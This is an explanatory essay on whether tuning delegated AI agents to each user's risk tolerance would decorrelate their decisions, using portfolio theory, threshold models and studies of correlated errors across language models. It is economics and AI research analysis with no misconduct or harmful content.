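# Per-user risk elicitation as a way to decorrelate delegated AI agents

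## What is being proposed, and what does it assume?

Per-user risk elicitation means measuring how much risk each user of an AI agent is willing to take, and setting that user's agent to match. Suppose a million people let agents built on one model book their travel, buy their insurance and invest their savings. Without information about their users' attitudes to risk, the agents all apply the same limit on acceptable risk. If a tight flight connection falls within that limit, all the agents will book it. If an insurer raises its price and the agents judge the policy no longer worth buying, a million households drop it in the same week. If shares start to look too risky, the agents sell them from a million portfolios. People deciding for themselves would have made different choices, some buying while others sold. The hope is that agents fitted to their users would differ in the same way.

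A delegated agent here makes decisions and acts for a user rather than only advising. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a similar criterion for the 30 products it catalogued. An agent had to make consequential decisions without continuous input, though it could still consult its user on critical ones. Nearly all 30 ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the shared model in the example is realistic. Delegation has not yet reached the example's million users. Agents ordered four Uber rides in the week of Halloween 2026, according to *Cztery kursy Ubera i znikomy ruch na Airbnb*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, and only 8% of travellers in an Expedia survey would be comfortable letting AI complete a purchase. Delegation may grow faster in finance. RateZip's *AI shopping has reached financial products. Here's where it stops* cites a June 2026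 McKinsey survey in which 11.7% of AI users had bought a financial product inside an AI tool in the past three months, though the figure does not show whether the user or the AI chose the product. OpenAI's agents became able to make payments in November 2026, but the user still confirms each purchase, according to *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*.

### Risk attitude in one lottery

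Risk attitude is a decision-maker's willingness to give up expected gain to avoid uncertainty, or to accept uncertainty to seek gain. The philosopher Johanna Thoma illustrates it in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* with a choice between £100 for certain and a 50% chance of £300. A risk-neutral agent considers only the average payoff, so it takes the gamble, which pays £150 on average. A risk-averse agent may take the £100.

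The certainty equivalent, the sure sum that the agent values as much as the gamble, measures the difference. Economists often model the utility of a sum of money x as x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ is the risk aversion coefficient, which is zero for a risk-neutral agent and higher for a more cautious one. At γ = 0.5, utility is proportional to the square root of x. The gamble's expected utility is then proportional to ½ × √300 ≈ 8.66, which is the square root of 75, so the certainty equivalent is £75 and the agent prefers the sure £100. At γ = 0.2, the certainty equivalent is £126 and the agent gambles. The agent's choice switches at γ ≈ 0.37.

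An agent with no information about its user still behaves as if it had some γ, which is its default risk attitude. Thoma points out that artificial agents are normally built to maximise the expected value of a stated objective, which makes them risk neutral about that objective. A designer who worries about imposing risks on strangers could instead follow a principle of the philosopher Lara Buchak and assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Either default gives every user the same γ. Risk elicitation replaces it with a γ specific to the user, and the term covers any procedure for finding out a person's risk tolerance, such as a plain question, a lottery task like the one above or a record of past choices.

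A shared γ has the most effect when the sure offer is close to the agents' certainty equivalent. If a million agents all have γ = 0.5, raising the sure offer from £74 to £76 moves all of them from the gamble to the sure money. If their γ values are instead spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.5, their certainty equivalents run from £111 down to £75, and raising the offer from £90 to £92 moves only about 5% of them.

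### Choosing alike and losing together

Choice correlation is the tendency of different users' agents to choose the same way or change course at the same time. Outcome correlation is the tendency of different users to gain or lose at the same time. Correlated choices do not always produce correlated outcomes. If a million agents all book tight connections, their users mostly won't miss them at the same time, because most flight delays have unrelated causes. But if the agents all buy the same shares, their users will gain or lose together.

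Thoma's lottery shows how much this matters. Give it to a million agents, once with a separate coin for each user and once with a single coin for everybody:

| Agents that gamble | Total winnings, separate coins | Total winnings, one shared coin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | about £150 million | £300 million or nothing |
| Half | about £125 million | £200 million or £50 million |
| None | £100 million | £100 million |

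With separate coins and every agent gambling, the total will land within £300,000 of £150 million about 95% of the time. Choice correlation is complete, but it does not harm the users as a group. If some agents became cautious, choices would be more varied, but the group could expect to make less money. Thoma uses this point to argue about how agents should be designed. In her example, a rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Over a hundred independent emergencies, the policy of always gambling has a less than 0.5% chance of saving fewer people than the safe policy. Someone who sets the behaviour of many agents therefore has a strong reason to make them all risk neutral, even where individual users would reasonably want what she calls personalisable risk settings.

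Her argument depends on independence, which the shared coin removes. Variety does help in that column. When half the agents refuse the gamble, the gap between the good and bad totals shrinks from £300 million to £150 million, though the half that gamble still win or lose together.

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) simulates firms that train trading agents on overlapping data towards similar objectives. When markets go from calm to stressed, the correlation of their positions stays roughly stable, but the risk that they suffer heavy losses together rises from 39.2% to 79.3%. The paper attributes the rise to a common stress signal that outweighs small differences between the agents. The simulation covers institutions rather than consumers' assistants, but its result is a reason not to judge the danger from agents' choices alone.

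### Proxy agents and off-the-shelf tools

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) works out in detail what fitting an agent to its user would involve. The OpenAI-funded report consists of three papers from the research organisation Rethink Priorities and starts with an example of two diners. Nate and Kate both value a fashionable restaurant more than twice as highly as a dull one, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table there. Nate tries for the fashionable restaurant, while Kate books the dull one. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds would have to treat them alike.

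The report sets out two models of such an assistant. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's risk attitude, as a personal assistant might. An off-the-shelf tool has a risk attitude chosen by its developer, and the user picks a tool from a menu. The report's example of a menu is three Charles Schwab investment portfolios, with 30%, 60% and 80% in shares. On figures for 1970 to 2014, the least risky would have returned 8.1% a year with a worst loss of 14%, and the riskiest 10% a year with a worst loss of 44.4%. Some designs fall between the two models, such as an agent that starts out risk neutral and becomes slightly cautious as it learns about a cautious user.

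The choice of model limits how much decorrelation (making the agents' behaviour less alike) is possible. Proxy agents could in principle hold as many risk attitudes as there are users. A menu of three portfolios allows only three, and agents that move only slightly from a common default still have similar risk attitudes.

Calibrating a proxy takes three steps:

1. Elicit the user's behaviour or judgements about choices under uncertainty.
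2. Fit a model of the risk attitude that lies behind them.
3. Use the model to choose actions that the user will approve of.

The middle step is hard because one answer can fit two agents that later act differently. Suppose a user values Thoma's gamble at £75. The square-root utility explains that answer, but so does a rule from Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, which can leave the value of money unchanged and square the probability of doing better than the worst outcome (0.5² × £300 = £75). Now add £100 to every outcome, making the choice one between a sure £200 and an even chance of £100 or £400. An agent with the square-root utility values the gamble at £225 and takes it, while an agent following Buchak's rule values it at £175 and refuses. Clatterbuck and her co-authors find no consensus on which theory describes real people and advise against building any of them in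 as the truth. They lean towards the off-the-shelf tool, with a simple question that sorts users into a few broad classes (five in their sketch).

Their case for calibration rests on benefits to the individual user, and it would hold even if there were only one user and one agent. An agent that shares its user's risk attitude is a better instrument of that person's agency. If people care about the risks themselves and not only about the results, a mismatch harms them even when the gamble pays off. A cautious person may also not trust an agent that takes big chances, while a bold one will find a timid agent frustrating.

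In their report, Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that fast, numerous and often correlated automated systems have already had unpredictable effects, citing flash crashes in markets dominated by high-speed trading. They also expect a few companies and a few models to dominate at first, so that decisions "previously being made by millions of different people" may effectively pass to just a few. But they place the first warning among harms that can arise even when agents are properly aligned with their users, and they do not propose calibration as a remedy for either problem. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) also treat calibration and correlation separately in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. They note that an agent's tolerance for particular risks may differ from its user's in ways that are hard to spot or fix. Elsewhere, they warn that agents trained on overlapping data and similar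 models may converge on the same strategies and herd. The claim that fitting agents to users would also prevent herding therefore needs its own argument.

### The chain of assumptions

The argument assumes that people differ in their tolerance for risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues report lottery experiments by economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which 56–81% of participants were risk averse, depending on the condition, 13–29% were risk neutral and 6–15% were risk seeking. Holt and Laury put typical risk aversion at around γ = 0.3 to 0.5. If that holds outside the laboratory, Thoma's choice would split a population of well-fitted agents, because the switch at γ ≈ 0.37 falls inside the range. But if the sure offer is cut from £100 to £10, the switch moves to γ ≈ 0.8 and nearly every agent gambles. Differences in tolerance produce different choices only when the gamble is a close call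 for many people.

The next assumption is that someone can measure the differences between users. Purely random measurement error would spread the agents' settings out just as real differences do, and a developer who wanted only variety could assign each agent a random γ. But random error makes agents match their users less well, and that match is the reason for asking users at all. Error that pushes everyone the same way is worse for decorrelation. For example, if most people choose the middle of a scale because it is the middle, their agents end up alike.

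In the last of the three calibration steps, the agent must act on what it has learned. Clatterbuck and her co-authors mostly leave this step aside as a practical matter. A user would find it hard to notice if the step failed. A million people could each fill in a questionnaire and receive an agent labelled "cautious" or "bold", and the agents could all still use the underlying model's original threshold for acceptable risk.

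Even if all of that works, the remedy fails unless risk attitude is what made the agents move together, and there are other candidates. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) lists the usual causes from research on financial crises: distress that spreads from one institution to another, a shock that hits many institutions at once, and crowded positions or debts that build up and then unwind abruptly. None of these requires the parties to have the same attitude to risk. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) goes further with a mathematical model of agents that have no shock in common and differ at random. Such differences would ordinarily cancel out in a large enough group, but agents in the model respond to each other more strongly in times of stress, and this alone keeps the group's average swinging however many agents there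 are. The simplest rival explanation is a shared mistake about the facts. If every agent underestimates the chance of a crash, both cautious and bold agents will hold more shares than they should.

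## If agents share beliefs, what can different risk attitudes change?

When agents choose how much of something to hold, different risk attitudes lead them to hold different amounts for their users, but the agents still buy and sell together. When agents can only accept or refuse, different attitudes can make them switch between the two at different times.

### How much to hold

A standard formula for dividing savings between shares and a safe asset has separate terms for beliefs and risk attitude. The economist Robert Merton derived it in 1969, and Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2019), in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, use it as a benchmark for real investors:

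fraction of savings in shares = expected excess return / (γ × variance)

The expected excess return is how much more the investor expects shares to return than the safe asset over a year. The variance is the square of the volatility, the standard deviation of yearly returns. Both are beliefs about the market, and only γ, the risk aversion coefficient, describes the investor's attitude to risk.

Suppose all the agents running on one model estimate an excess return of 5% and a volatility of 18%, which makes the variance 0.0324. Then bad news lowers their shared estimate of the return to 2%.

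| γ | In shares at 5% | In shares at 2% | Sold, as part of total savings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 77% | 31% | 46% |
| 4 | 39% | 15% | 23% |
| 8 | 19% | 8% | 12% |

Every agent sells 60% of its holding at the same moment, so the bold agent still has four times as much in shares as the cautious one. A change in the agents' shared estimate of risk works in the same way. If the volatility estimate rises from 18% to 25% while the expected return stays at 5%, every agent sells about 48% of its shares.

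Fitting γ to each user therefore makes the portfolios differ. But each agent's holding is a fixed multiple of the same changing estimate, so the correlation between any two agents' movements stays at exactly 1. Taking logarithms shows why:

log(fraction in shares) = log(expected excess return) − log(variance) − log(γ)

A γ that stays fixed drops out of every change.

Nor do varied attitudes reduce the total amount sold. If a third of users have each γ in the table and all have equal savings, the group's shareholding falls from 45% of its savings to 18%, a drop of 27 percentage points. If every agent had γ = 4, the drop would be only 23 points. The total depends on the average of 1/γ, and the bold agents raise that average by more than the cautious agents lower it. Giving everybody a γ of about 3.4 would produce the same total sale as the varied group. (All of this leaves aside the fall in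 prices that such heavy selling would cause.)

The direction of a trade depends on beliefs too. Any rise in the expected return leads both cautious and bold agents to buy, and if the expected return falls to zero, they all want to hold no shares. Agents that follow this formula with one shared estimate and fixed γ values never trade in opposite directions, whereas people deciding for themselves may.

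Limits on borrowing create an exception. At an expected excess return of 5%, an agent with γ = 1 would want to hold shares worth 154% of its user's savings. Giglio and colleagues note that most of the private investors they studied find it hard to borrow to invest. An agent that cannot borrow would hold 100%, and it would sell nothing until the expected excess return fell below 3.24%. Mildly bad news would therefore make the cautious agents sell some of their shares, while the boldest would sell none.

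Risk attitudes can also change. A user who loses a job may become more cautious, and an agent that learns of this will sell for a reason other agents do not share. Asking users repeatedly could therefore make agents' trades somewhat less correlated than a single questionnaire at sign-up would. It could also make them more correlated, if a frightening week in the markets made all the users more cautious at once.

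### The same mix in different amounts

Tobin (1958) proved in *Liquidity Preference as Behavior Towards Risk* that, under certain conditions, a bold user and a cautious user with the same beliefs should hold the same mix of risky assets and differ only in how much they keep in cash. His investor can hold riskless cash alongside any number of risky assets, and judges a portfolio only by its expected return and standard deviation. For each level of expected return, the investor looks for the combination of assets with the least risk. Tobin showed that to double the expected return, the investor should double the amount of every risky asset and take the money from cash, which leaves the proportions among the risky assets unchanged.

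Investors with the same beliefs need only two funds, one holding cash and one holding the same mix of risky assets for everyone. Their attitude to risk determines how they divide their savings between the two. Economists call this two-fund separation.

For example, suppose agents expect company A's shares to beat cash by 4% with a volatility of 20%, and company B's by 6% with a volatility of 30%. If the two companies' returns are unrelated, Merton's formula applies to each separately. An agent with γ = 2 puts 50% of savings in A, 33% in B and the rest in cash. An agent with γ = 8 puts 12.5% in A and 8.3% in B. Both hold A and B in a ratio of three to two. If a shared error raises the estimate for B from 6% to 9%, both agents switch to equal amounts of A and B, so the error affects every portfolio that contains risky assets. The cautious user loses less from the error only because less of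 that user's savings is invested in shares.

Tobin's conditions matter for agents that do more than invest. He notes that without a riskless asset, an investor has no reason to keep to the common mix and may prefer a riskier one with a higher return. Many consumer decisions also lack a riskless option. For example, every route home may carry some chance of a missed connection, so a cautious agent and a bold one with the same beliefs could choose different flights. Similarly, a bold investor who has run out of cash and cannot borrow can take more risk only by changing the mix.

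Some people's attitudes to risk differ in kind, not just degree. Tobin's "risk-lovers" would give up expected return for a chance of an unusually large gain. They hold as much of the risky asset as they can, whatever the interest rate. An agent fitted to such a user would keep its holdings while the others sold. Judging by Holt and Laury's lottery experiments, these users are probably a small minority. Tobin also considered risk-averse investors who respond to a higher return by taking less risk, because the higher return lets them have more security. He found this possible in general but almost ruled out under the quadratic utility function he used as his main example.

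### Adding private errors

Agents running on one model need not produce identical estimates. They may read different documents, or give different answers to the same question because language models generate text with some randomness. Suppose each agent's estimate is the sum of a shared part, which moves every agent's estimate equally, and a private part, which is independent of everybody else's. The correlation between two agents' estimates is then:

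correlation = shared variance / (shared variance + private variance)

The shared variance is in the numerator because only the shared part makes two estimates move together. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* applies the same formula to the part of trading agents' behaviour that the gap between price and true value does not explain.

If the shared part of each agent's estimate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and the private part 1 point, the variances are 9 and 1, and the correlation between the agents' estimates is 0.9. Merton's formula divides each estimate by γ times the variance of returns to get a holding, so the holding of an agent with γ = 8 swings a quarter as far as that of an agent with γ = 2. But scaling the holdings down doesn't change their correlation, which remains 0.9 whatever the agents' γ values, as long as neither agent reaches a borrowing limit.

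Using different models can lower the correlation between agents, which changing γ cannot do. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* divides the shared errors into those from the model family and those from the common environment, such as news that every agent reads. Suppose in the example the model contributes 4 of the 9 units of shared variance and the news contributes 5. Two agents on the same model still have a correlation of 0.9, while two agents on unrelated models have a correlation of 0.5.

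For society, the error in the average of all the agents' estimates can matter more than the correlation between any two of them. If N agents have equal variances and every pair has the same correlation, then:

variance of the average = correlation × variance + (1 − correlation) × variance / N

In the example, a single agent's estimate has a variance of 10. The average of ten agents has a variance of 9.1, and the average of a million has a variance of about 9. Averaging more agents cancels out their private errors, but it cannot reduce the variance below the correlation between agents times the variance of a single estimate, which is 9 here. The average of ten such agents is therefore about as accurate as the average of 1.1 fully independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a value not much better, with ten agents on one model equivalent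 to about 1.4 independent forecasters, although *Machine Spirits* (2026) found noticeable differences between the price forecasts of agents on the same model.

A lower correlation does not guarantee a lower floor. Suppose a developer adds random noise to every agent's estimate, raising the standard deviation of the private part from 1 point to 3. The correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.5, but the variance of each estimate rises to 18, so the floor is still 0.5 × 18 = 9. Users receive worse estimates, and the group remains exposed to the same shared error. Anyone who tests whether personalised agents have become less correlated should therefore check that the shared error has shrunk.

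Different instructions do not remove the floor either. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives a similar limit for AI agents that extract information using the same base model, and concludes that varied prompts cannot remove errors common to all the agents. Telling an agent that its user is cautious is one such prompt variation. It adds no evidence about the market, so there is little reason to expect it to correct a shared mistake.

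Rare disasters follow the same logic. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model a large group of agents that a common shock may hit, where some agents can be more exposed than others. They measure the danger by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 5%. Suppose a shock has a 2% chance and would cost the average user £1,000. The worst 5% of cases then consist of the shock (2%) and outcomes with no loss (3%), so the expected shortfall is £400 per user, however many users there are.

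If equal numbers of users instead have γ values of 2, 4 and 8, and their losses are proportional to their shareholdings, the shock costs them about £1,714, £857 and £429 respectively. The average loss is still £1,000 and the expected shortfall is still £400, because Nagaraj and Lee's result for large groups depends only on average exposure. Fitting agents to their users would therefore move the expected shortfall in the same direction as it moved the users' average exposure. A wider spread around the same average would leave the shortfall unchanged, but would shift the larger losses to users who had agreed to take more risk.

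### Decisions with only two answers

Many delegated decisions are yes-or-no choices, such as whether to book a tight connection or renew an insurance policy. In such cases, risk attitude sets a threshold, and the agent accepts if its estimate of the chance of success is above it.

This time the terms of the bet stay fixed and the agents' shared estimate of the odds changes. Winning would increase a user's savings by half, and losing would cut them by half. Under the utility formula used for Thoma's lottery, a risk-neutral agent accepts if it puts the chance of winning above 0.50. An agent with γ = 1.15 requires a chance of about 0.65, and one with γ = 2.5 requires about 0.80.

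The table compares a population whose agents all have a default threshold of 0.65 with one whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0.50 to 0.80.

| Change in the shared estimate | Accepting, one threshold | Accepting, varied thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 0% to 100% | 33% to 67% |
| 0.70 to 0.75 | 100% to 100% | 67% to 83% |
| 0.85 to 0.45 | 100% to 0% | 100% to 0% |

When the estimate rises from 0.60 to 0.70, the whole uniform population switches, compared with a third of the varied one. After a further rise to 0.75, a sixth of the varied population switches and nobody in the uniform one does. The varied population reacts to more news but less to each item. If the estimate climbs from 0.50 to 0.80 in small steps, every agent in both populations switches once, but the uniform agents all switch in one step while the varied agents switch at different points throughout the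 climb. A large enough change, like the fall from 0.85 to 0.45, makes everybody in both populations switch.

Different risk attitudes can therefore reduce choice correlation here even when beliefs are identical. Suppose the shared estimate for each new bet is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.50 and 0.80. Two agents with the same threshold in that range make perfectly correlated decisions. With thresholds of 0.60 and 0.70, the correlation falls to 0.5, and with thresholds of 0.55 and 0.75, it falls to 0.2.

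The cautious agent still never accepts a bet that the bold one refuses, and a rise in the shared estimate never makes any agent withdraw. As in the portfolio, no agent moves in the opposite direction from the others, though some move later.

Varied thresholds may reduce or increase the number of agents that act on a shared belief error, depending on the error's size. Suppose the true chance of winning is 0.50, at which no agent in either population should accept. If all the agents estimate it at 0.70, every uniform agent accepts by mistake, compared with two-thirds of the varied ones. But if they all estimate it at 0.62, the uniform agents correctly refuse, while 40% of the varied agents accept. Variety therefore makes it less likely that every agent makes the mistake, but more likely that some do. Agents that accept the same bet win or lose together, while those that accept separate bets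 can have different results.

The thresholds also depend on the size of the stake. If the bet involves 5% of the user's savings instead of half, the same range of γ, from 0 to 2.5, produces thresholds only between 0.50 and about 0.53. If the shared estimate rose from 0.49 to 0.54, every agent would switch from declining the bet to accepting it, despite their different risk attitudes. In this model, fitted risk attitudes could separate agents' decisions about a mortgage or a change of career but would hardly affect small purchases.

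Tobin described a similar effect that comes from different beliefs rather than different risk attitudes. He was explaining an idea he attributed to Keynes about why people hold cash when bonds pay interest. Suppose each investor feels certain about next year's interest rate on perpetual bonds, whose price falls when the rate rises. An investor who expects 5% does best by holding only bonds when today's rate is above about 4.76%, and only cash when it is below. An investor who expects 6% switches at about 5.66%. In general, the switching point is the expected rate divided by one plus the expected rate. Risk attitude plays no part because each investor feels certain. Total demand for cash still changes smoothly with the interest rate because investors expect different rates. Tobin quotes Keynes's remark that the stability of the system depends on "a variety of opinion about what is uncertain."

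### What delegation takes away

People who make their own decisions differ in both their beliefs and their risk attitudes. Giglio and colleagues surveyed clients of the asset manager Vanguard 21 times between February 2017 and June 2020, and compared 46,419 responses with the clients' investments. The average forecast for the next year's stock return was 4.6%, but a tenth of responses were −1% or lower and a tenth were 10% or higher.

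The researchers then broke down the variation in these forecasts, using only people who had answered at least five times. Changes shared by everyone accounted for 5%, and lasting differences between individuals for 47.5%. Most of the rest was a mixture of individual changes of opinion and errors in the answers. Age, gender, wealth, location and similar characteristics explained only a small part of the lasting differences, so a developer could not easily infer a user's opinions from a profile.

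These figures give a rough correlation for people, which can be compared with the correlation of 1 for agents with identical estimates. Lasting optimism or pessimism drops out of changes over time, as a fixed γ does. Common movements explain about 4 percentage points of the remaining 52.5% of variation, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 between two investors' changing forecasts. The true correlation is probably higher, because careless or confused answers count as private variation here. The sample is wealthier and older than the general population, but Giglio and colleagues found a similar pattern in a separate survey run by the RAND Corporation, in which common movements explained around 1% of the variation and lasting individual differences explained 50–60%.

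People also act only weakly on their beliefs. Under Merton's formula with γ = 4 and a volatility of 20%, each additional percentage point of expected return should add 6.25 percentage points to the fraction of savings in shares. Among the Vanguard clients, it added about 0.7 points, or about 1.2 after correcting for errors in the survey answers. Among investors who traded often, checked their accounts regularly, felt very confident and used tax-advantaged accounts, the figure reached about 3.6, though with a wide margin of error. Changes in clients' beliefs did little to predict when they would trade, but when they did trade, beliefs helped explain whether they bought or sold.

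During the stock market crash of March 2020, for example, the clients' average expected return fell by more than four percentage points. An investor following the formula, again with γ = 4 and a volatility of 20%, would have moved about 25% of total savings out of shares, but the clients changed their portfolios only a little.

Differences in risk tolerance have a similarly weak effect on what people do. *Heterogeneity in Expectations, Risk Tolerance, and Household Stock Shares* uses a survey that measured the same people's beliefs and risk tolerance. Both were associated with how much stock they held, and their relative importance matched the theory. But even after the researchers allowed for survey errors, the associations were only about 5% as strong as standard theories predict.

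A delegated agent could apply the formula promptly and in full, where a person might forget to check the account or doubt their own forecast. That may well serve an individual user better. Across the group, though, it would replace many private opinions with one shared estimate and remove the delays that kept people from acting on the same news at the same time. Fitting γ to each user would restore the differences in how much risk users take, which the default risk attitude had also removed, but it would not restore the differences in opinion or timing.

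Different risk thresholds could make up for some of the lost variety of opinion in decisions with only two answers. In these decisions, lasting optimism has the same effect as a lower threshold. An agent that adds 0.05 to the shared estimate and requires 0.70 accepts at the same point as one that adds nothing and requires 0.65. Thresholds spread evenly from 0.50 to 0.80 have a standard deviation of about 0.09. If people's opinions about the odds also had lasting, unrelated differences with a standard deviation of 0.10, the points at which they switched answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.13. If they all delegated to agents with the same belief and the same default threshold, that figure would fall to zero, and fitting the thresholds to users would bring it back to 0.09. Restoring the rest would mean asking users what they expect to happen as well as how much risk they will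 accept, and agents that acted on those expectations would also act on users' mistakes.

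## How alike are the beliefs and errors of today's AI agents?

In the examples so far, agents on one model had estimates that were identical or correlated at 0.9. Most researchers have instead measured how alike the errors of different models are. Among leading models, the correlation is usually between 0.4 and 0.6. Agents that share a model and differ only in their risk setting are probably more alike than that.

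### Trading decisions by seven models

For *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Jillian Ross and four colleagues at MIT and Harvard gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. In each scenario, a share's price differed from its true value by a known amount. The researchers varied this amount, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. They ran every scenario five times on each model and averaged the answers.

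They then split each model's action into a part that corrects the mispricing and a remainder:

action = slope × gap + remainder

The slope, estimated by regression, measures how strongly that model usually responds to a gap. Suppose a share worth $120 trades at $100, and a model typically buys 1.5 shares for every dollar of underpricing. The corrective part of its response to this $20 gap is 30 shares. If it buys 36, the remainder is 6. Two models have correlated remainders if they tend to buy more than their own slopes predict in the same scenarios.

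Across the 21 pairings of the seven models, more capable pairs had more strongly correlated remainders. A regression on each pair's average capability and whether both models came from the same company explained 47.5% of the variation in these correlations using users' ratings in Chatbot Arena as the measure of capability, and 58.0% using scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Coming from the same company made no significant difference.

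The sample is small, however. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model could shift the result considerably. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, and the most capable was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two capability scores also rank some models differently. GPT-5.4 nano is second from bottom on MMLU-Pro among the eight models with listed scores, but third from top in Chatbot Arena.

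A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over any number of models could not bring the variance below about 0.010, which implies an average correlation of roughly 0.48. Individual decisions would be less correlated, because averaging five answers per scenario had already removed much of the randomness.

Remainders can be correlated without a shared mistake. The regression used only the gap, so the remainder includes a model's responses to trends, volatility and analysts. Two models that both sensibly followed the analysts would therefore have correlated remainders. The remainder may also reflect risk attitude, since a cautious model would buy less when volatility was high. A personal risk setting that works like γ in Merton's formula would not break up that part of the correlation, because it only scales an agent's responses.

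### When the shared information is wrong

Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in a single share over 100 rounds. The share's true value starts at $100, jumps to $120 a third of the way through and drops to $90 after two-thirds. The AI agents all run on one model. They receive a noisy signal of the true value and trade alongside "noise traders", who buy and sell at random. The price rises when buy orders outnumber sell orders.

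Similar behaviour helped in this market. As AI agents replaced random traders, the average distance between price and true value fell steadily for all three models tested. With only AI agents trading, the average error was about $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The error was smaller for models that placed larger orders for a given gap, with Gemini placing the largest and Sonnet the smallest.

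The researchers then added eight market comments to what every agent read each round. In the control version, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, and every order the agents placed moved the price towards the true value. In the misleading version, all eight comments claimed that the signal overstated the share's value by 25–30% and told agents to trade on a lower figure. Pricing error then rose with the number of AI agents. When they made up the whole market, the error was five to seven times as high as in a market of random traders. Only 68% of orders from Gemini 2.0 Flash went in the right direction, compared with 54% from Haiku and 42% from Sonnet.

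The jump to $120 shows how this happens. While the price is still near $100, an agent that trusts the signal buys. An agent that believes the signal is 25% too high puts the value at $96 and sells. With that belief, a cautious agent would sell fewer shares than a bold one, but neither would buy.

This experiment is better evidence about agents obeying the same bad advice than about errors that arise inside a model. Every agent in a run had the same model and received the same commentary, so the results cannot separate the two influences. The researchers ran the market only five times per setting in the first experiment and three times in the second. Trading never changes the share's true value, and no better-informed trader is there to profit by buying the underpriced share. Identical starting portfolios also made the agents more alike, because they ran out of cash or shares at similar times.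 Real users start with different portfolios, which would weaken that effect.

When trading agents all share one model, how accurately they price can depend heavily on which model it is. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran markets of 20 agents, with every agent in a market on the same model. The share was always worth 14 units, and the agents had enough information to work that out. Agents on DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B priced it almost perfectly, while those on the older Llama 3.1 70B were typically wrong by nearly 11 units.

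Yet in both good and bad markets, agents expected recent price trends to continue. After a 10% price rise, they raised their forecast of the return over the next ten rounds by about 6 percentage points. They also followed their own forecasts much more closely than the Vanguard clients studied by Giglio and colleagues did. This supports the concern that delegation would remove the delays that keep people from trading on the same news at once, though most of the models were older.

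### Errors outside finance

Multiple-choice tests allow a comparison of far more models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

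More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Unlike in the trading scenarios, sharing a company also increased agreement, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, after allowing for accuracy and other features. Some of the agreement may reflect tempting wrong answers, since Kim and colleagues could not separate near misses from absurd choices.

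They also simulated how correlated judgements would affect hiring. Twenty firms ranked the same applicants for the same job, each using a randomly chosen language model, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, though some of those may have been poor candidates. The figure would be only 0.3% if the rankings were unrelated, and 75% if every firm used the same model. Using different models therefore made the decisions much less alike, but still far from independent.

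Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better and compared their choices with reference judgements. These are the results on 400 pairs of answers:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
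| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The average correlation between leading models from different companies was 0.42, about the same as among the Gemini models (0.40). Adjusting for how hard the small models found each pair hardly changed the correlation among leading models. On a second set of questions, about safety, the correlation among GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok was 0.60 and their accuracy was only 71%, so their correlation can be high even on tests where they make many mistakes.

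Faulty reference judgements could explain part of the 0.56. If they were wrong for 2% of the pairs, the judges would all be marked wrong on those pairs. Judges who appeared to be wrong 8% of the time would then have an error correlation of about 0.23, even if their real errors were independent. That is about 40% of the measured figure.

Average correlations can also hide how often every model fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models all got the same 16 of 480 questions (3.3%) wrong in one test. A standard statistical model based on their average correlation of 0.46 predicts only 0.1%. The gap remained when the researchers kept just one model from each company, though its exact size is uncertain because 16 questions is a small sample. Still, measuring joint failures directly is a better way to assess the risk of a million agents making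 the same mistake at once than inferring it from pairs.

Models disagree more noticeably on some tasks without a clear right answer. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared how models from seven companies scored the same earnings calls, in which firms discuss their results with investors, on 13 measures. Where the models disagreed more, analysts and investors did not go on to disagree more. The models' differences therefore seem to come largely from their own quirks, which agents running on the same model would share.

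### Forecasts by models and by people

Answers to test questions differ somewhat from the beliefs that matter for a gamble, which are mostly about how likely things are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77.

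That number exaggerates how much the models' beliefs have in common. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Because the same outcome is subtracted from every forecast, the errors can be correlated even when the forecasts are not. For example, if two people forecast the same fair coin tosses, and their guesses vary independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, their errors would have a correlation of 0.96.

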